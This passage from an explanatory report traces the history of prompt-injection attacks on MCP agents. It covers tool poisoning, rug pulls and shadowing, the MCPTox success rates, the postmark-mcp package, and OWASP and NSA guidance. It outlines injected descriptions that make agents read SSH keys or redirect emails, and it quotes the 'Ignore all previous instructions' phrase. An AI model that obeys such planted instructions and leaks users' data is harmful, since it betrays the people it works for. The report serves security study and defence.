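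Microsoft's advice had improved, however. The company now recommended treating a tool description like the agent's own instructions and, for important agents, reviewing every change to it. It also recommended turning off the setting that gives an agent access to all of a server's tools, and inspecting what tool calls send out. That inspection might have caught the invoices even if nobody had noticed the new description.

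### What clients and registries can catch

In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) examined seven MCP clients for tool poisoning. They rated the risk low to medium for Claude Desktop and Claude Code, medium for Google's Gemini CLI, medium to high for Cursor and Continue, and high for Cline. Their ratings for Langflow, a tool for building agents visually, ranged from low to high.

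Eleven months after Invariant's experiments on Cursor, Huang and colleagues found it still highly susceptible to hidden inputs and to "cross-tool poisoning", which is much the same as tool shadowing. Cursor shows commands and asks for approval in the terminal before it runs them, but its display may cut off the malicious text. The researchers also describe MCPoison, a rug pull in a configuration file, which let an attacker run code on a user's computer through an MCP configuration that the user had approved once. Cursor has issued fixes, including version 1.3, but the researchers still consider its way of trusting MCP servers risky.

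They rated Claude Desktop more favorably because it scans incoming text for commands, keeps the user's instructions separate from tool output and asks for approval before most dangerous actions. That rating is fair for tool poisoning but less reassuring about the GitHub attack, which Invariant carried out on Claude Desktop. The ratings are also judgments on a rough scale, based partly on published reports, so a one-step gap between two clients doesn't mean much.

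According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, most clients as of March 2026 treated installing a server as proof that the user trusted it. That policy does not protect users against a rug pull.

Registries and catalogs, where people find servers to install, can do some of the checking for them. Microsoft advises companies to keep their own list of approved publishers and servers, but in its finance scenario the malicious server was on the approved list. A reviewer can only judge the description a server has at the time of the review. If the server runs on its developer's machines, the developer can change the description later without anyone downloading a new version. To catch this, the registry would have to keep checking, or the client would have to compare the description with the approved one each time.

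### Labels in the protocol

MCP servers can label their tools with tool annotations, which were not a response to Invariant. They entered the specification on 26 March 2025, six days before Invariant's first notice. Servers can use them to indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If a server provides no annotations, the client should assume the least safe option for each.

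The obvious weakness is that a malicious server can supply false labels. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. The maintainers decided to call all the labels hints and to tell clients to distrust those from untrusted servers.

In March 2026 the maintainers returned to the subject on the Model Context Protocol blog, because people had proposed five sets of additions. They assessed the proposals using Willison's lethal trifecta and did not name Invariant. As an example, they described an attack in which researchers put malicious instructions in a Google Calendar event. The agent read the event through a calendar server and also had a tool for running code on the user's computer, which an attacker could use to get data out. Each tool was useful by itself, so the maintainers preferred labels that help a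 client detect dangerous combinations.

One possible label would mark tools that read untrusted text. After the agent used such a tool, the client could require approval for anything that might send data out, much as miki123211 had wanted on Hacker News. In the Pacman attack, the client would have asked for approval before the agent opened the pull request. GitHub's server is trustworthy, so false labels would not be a problem there.

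The same GitHub tool can read files from public or private projects, so the client can't learn from a fixed label on the tool which kind of project a result came from. The label would have to come with each result. A new interest group on annotations, led by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, is considering whether to allow this, among other questions. Morrow and Reichel also wrote the proposal for trust and sensitivity labels, based on gaps their companies had found while running MCP.

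When the group adopted its charter on 20 April 2026, the four proposals on its agenda, including that one, were all still drafts, according to the Model Context Protocol site. The group can recommend changes but not make them. Even if the protocol adopts the labels, clients will have to act on them, and in March no client showed the existing ones in its approval prompts. The maintainers said of the labels, "They aren't enforcement." For a guarantee that a tool can't leak data, they pointed developers to network controls and sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't reach the rest of the computer.

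## How Invariant's terms entered security research, standards and the market

People outside Invariant were using the terms "tool poisoning" and "rug pull" within a week of the company's first notice, partly because of an article on the blogging site DEV Community. *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security* was published on 6 April 2025 under the name Elena Cross. It described four dangers of MCP. Invariant had already described three of them: tool poisoning, the rug pull and tool shadowing. The fourth was an older kind of bug, careless code that lets an attacker run commands on the server. The article credited Invariant only with tool poisoning, and closed by promoting ScanMCP.com, which it presented as a hypothetical scanner.

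Several people on Hacker News suspected that an AI had written Elena Cross's article. One could find no other trace of her, and another thought the article was marketing meant to profit from Invariant's report. Nobody proved either suspicion. Beurer-Kellner commented that the scenarios were his company's and linked to the original. Willison cited the article three days after it appeared, so a second-hand summary helped bring Invariant's terms to a much larger audience.

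### How much was new

On his own site, Beurer-Kellner described the attack as prompt injection by a new route, the tool description, and Invariant didn't claim to have found a new kind of attack. Beurer-Kellner and his colleague Fischer knew the older routes well because they had helped write AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for attacks hidden in the data that tools return.

In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated an attack very similar to the GitHub case, using ChatGPT plug-ins, which let the chatbot work with outside services. ChatGPT read a malicious web page through one plug-in, followed the page's instructions to fetch the user's email through another, and sent out a summary. In both cases, the malicious instructions were in text that trustworthy tools retrieved.

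Hou and colleagues had also raised concerns about tool descriptions in a survey of MCP's security threats, published in the last days of March 2025. They warned that wording in a description can push a model to choose one tool over its rivals, which is manipulation but not theft.

Invariant added a working demonstration of data theft through a tool description, in a program that many developers used, and a set of names for such attacks. Later researchers give it about that much credit. *MCP-ITP* (2026), a paper on generating these attacks automatically, says Beurer-Kellner and Fischer were the first to reveal how severe they were in MCP, which is a narrower claim than saying the pair invented them. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reuses the hidden instructions from Invariant's adding tool almost word for word in its first test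 of MCP clients, but with a different file from the SSH folder.

The security firm Trail of Bits calls the same attack "line jumping" because the server's text reaches the model as soon as the client connects, before the user has approved any call. This name is arguably better than "tool poisoning", since it conveys why approving individual calls doesn't solve the problem. But Microsoft and most of the researchers say "tool poisoning", despite a complaint on Hacker News that "poisoned tool" would be more accurate. On its *Model Context Protocol* page, Trail of Bits offers a free wrapper that remembers a server's configuration from first use and asks the user to approve any change. Invariant had recommended a similar defense against rug pulls.

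"Tool shadowing" has been less widely adopted. Huang and colleagues used the term "cross-tool poisoning" instead, and the security organization OWASP uses "shadow" to describe an MCP server that employees run without their company's approval.

### Measuring tool poisoning

Invariant had shown that tool poisoning could work but not how often. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) set out to measure its success rate in *MCPTox*. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and used language models to help write 1,348 test cases, which they checked by hand.

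In each test, the model sees a server's real tools plus one poisoned tool, and the user asks for something ordinary. The attack succeeds only if the model uses one of the real tools to do the harm. There were three kinds of attack:

- **A fake everyday tool.** The user asks for the time, and the description of a time-telling tool says to read the SSH key first. These attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time on average.
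- **A fake background check.** The user asks for a new file. The description of a "security check" that nobody requested says to read the SSH key before any file operation. The average was 26.7%.
- **A changed input.** The user asks to send an email, and another tool's description says to put a different address in the recipient field. The average was 46.7%.

The most successful kind of attack is the one Invariant used in its second experiment, which diverted emails. Wang and colleagues suggest that models miss it because the user wanted the call and only one input has been changed.

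The researchers tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 20 setups. The average attack success rate across all setups was 36.5%. It was highest against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and lowest against Qwen3-14b with reasoning off, at 5.1%. Hardly any model recognized the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still less than 3% of the time. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the instruction.

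The benchmark also defines success strictly. In 18.9% of the failures, the description deceived the model, but the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers counted this as a failure because it was less stealthy, though it could still harm the user. However, the tests recorded the calls a model attempted without an approval dialog, so they measure the model's susceptibility and not the risk in any particular client.

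Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. They have good evidence that reasoning makes models more vulnerable, since turning it on raised Qwen3-32b's attack success rate from 23.7% to 58.5%. Their evidence on model size is mixed. The largest Qwen3 model was less vulnerable than the 32b version, and Phi-4, a fairly small model, had a rate of 70.2%.

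One of their results may reflect Invariant's own influence. Invariant had put its hidden instructions inside a tag reading "IMPORTANT", and the researchers tried adding the same tag to their attacks. The tag made the attacks slightly more successful on average, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it cut the success rate of the changed-input attack from 47.7% to 6.4%. The model may have learned to distrust that kind of label, although the experiment can't show why the rate fell. If so, the distrust didn't extend to the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions", since the same attacks worked about half the time when they opened with it.

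The researchers also tested whether tool poisoning needed a separate benchmark. They took attacks from InjecAgent, an older test that hides instructions in tools' output, and moved them into tool descriptions. Almost none worked against Qwen3-8b. A bare command in a description gives the model no cue to act, whereas the MCPTox descriptions specify when to act and include a pretext. This is a good reason to test the two attacks separately, but both exploit the same weakness, which is that the model treats untrusted text as an instruction.

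These results are from 2025, on models that are now several generations old. The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the forum, still quoted the 72.8% figure when it covered Microsoft's warning of June 2026, but the figure does not measure current models. The closest newer evidence is the 720 failed attempts against Claude Code's auto mode in August 2026. They suggest a large improvement, but they tested prompt injection against one product with its defenses on, and a direct comparison with MCPTox would need the same test cases.

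### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, the firm Koi Security found what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, was available on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, and imitated a legitimate tool for sending email. After fifteen clean releases, version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied the attacker on every email an agent sent, according to The Hacker News.

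In this theft, the agent sent the right email to the right person, and ordinary program code added the extra recipient. Nobody tricked a model, so the theft does not prove Invariant's warning, although it resembles the diverted emails in Invariant's second experiment and the patient build-up of trust resembles a rug pull. Invariant's fingerprint check compares tool descriptions, so it would not have detected a new line of code elsewhere in the package. To protect themselves, users would have needed to stay on a version they had inspected or have somebody review the new one.

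If anything, the case supports the commenter anaisbetts, who had argued in April that a malicious server doesn't need to fool an AI when it can do the damage itself. It also supports Invariant's comparison with the Python Package Index, where attackers were already adding harmful code to trusted packages.

Attackers still succeed with that older method. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks depend on, was on the Python Package Index for three hours in March 2026 and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. Actual thefts through poisoned descriptions are harder to identify, since Microsoft named no victims in its 2026 warning.

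### Incident databases, OWASP and the NSA

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, holds a copy of Invariant Labs' post on the GitHub case as report 5264, which makes the post easier to find and cite. The post describes a demonstration with invented repositories, so its inclusion isn't evidence of actual harm.

OWASP matters more because companies use its lists of common security risks to decide what to check. In December 2025 it published a list of the top ten risks for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list with a real case for most entries. The case for the fourth, "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", was the "GitHub MCP exploit". Invariant wasn't named there, but a public draft of the entry, *ASI04*, links to the company's post.

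The draft also wrongly describes the attack as a malicious public tool with hidden instructions in its metadata, which is tool poisoning. In Invariant's demonstration, the tool was GitHub's own and the instructions were in a public issue. Nobody had tampered with the supply chain. The case fits better under the list's first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack", where Sotiropoulos and colleagues put a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The classification matters because a company that follows the supply-chain advice will vet and sign its tools, which would not stop the GitHub attack.

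OWASP is also preparing a separate top ten for MCP, and "Tool Poisoning" is third in the beta version. OWASP defines the term much more broadly than Invariant did, to cover attacks that compromise tools, plug-ins or their outputs. By that definition, a weather tool that returns a false forecast to mislead an agent would count. The project's overview doesn't mention Invariant.

The clearest official credit to Invariant comes from the US National Security Agency. Its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), describes the GitHub and WhatsApp attacks and cites three of Invariant's posts, including the one on toxic flows. It lists both attacks among MCP security issues "identified and/or exploited in the real world", a phrase loose enough to include demonstrations. Its account of the WhatsApp attack is accurate. It blames the GitHub attack on overly broad permissions, as the skeptics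 on Hacker News had, but it also says these let "malicious or compromised tools" read private repositories, which is much the same mistake as in OWASP's draft. Tool poisoning, Invariant's first idea, had become so familiar that people were reading it into toxic flows, its second.

Microsoft, which credited Invariant by name a month later, used OWASP's list more carefully. It classified its finance scenario as tool misuse and supply-chain risk. The supply-chain label fits here because the attacker alters a tool that the company depends on.

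### Snyk and the scanner

Snyk announced its purchase of Invariant on 24 June 2025, four weeks after the GitHub post. The sale shows that a large security company wanted Invariant's team and products, but Snyk didn't disclose the price.

Snyk continued to maintain MCP-scan and later renamed it Agent Scan. The scanner now also examines agent skills, which are folders of written instructions that people download to teach an agent a task. Skills are an obvious next place to look for Invariant's attack because they already consist of instructions, whereas a poisoned tool description has to hide instructions in text that is supposed to be a label. The directory skills.sh displays Snyk's audits alongside the skills it lists, so people can see warnings before they install a skill.

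Wang and colleagues cite MCP-scan as an example of a tool that could strip suspicious commands from descriptions. MCP-scan has many competitors, including four scanners that the NSA suggests for finding insecure MCP servers on a network: MCP Scanner, Ramparts, CyberMCP and Proximity.

Snyk owns Invariant and sells protection against the attacks Invariant named, so it has an interest in presenting Invariant as the field's pioneer, and its praise is weak evidence. The credit from Wang's team and Microsoft is stronger evidence, because neither gains anything by sending readers to Invariant.

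### Other reasons for the attention

Invariant's first notice was well timed, coming six days after OpenAI announced support for MCP on 26 March 2025, when a standard that had begun with one AI company was spreading to others. Wang and colleagues counted tens of thousands of servers in less than a year. The NSA thinks MCP spread faster than its security developed, which would have drawn researchers to it eventually, even without Invariant. Trail of Bits was working on the same weakness that April.

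Other companies' products were also vulnerable to data leaks that did not depend on MCP. Mayraz's attack on GitLab Duo came out three days before Invariant's GitHub post. In June, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data without the user clicking anything. For a large company, EchoLeak was arguably more alarming than the GitHub case, because it affected a finished product that staff already used and did not require them to choose a server or ignore an approval prompt.

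OWASP's work on agents had started even earlier. Sotiropoulos and colleagues date its first documents, including a catalog of threats, to February 2025, before Invariant had published anything about MCP. Without Invariant, OWASP would very probably still have produced a top ten for agents that included prompt injection. Invariant's influence is easier to see in OWASP's examples and wording, especially the term "tool poisoning", which now has its own entry on the MCP list.
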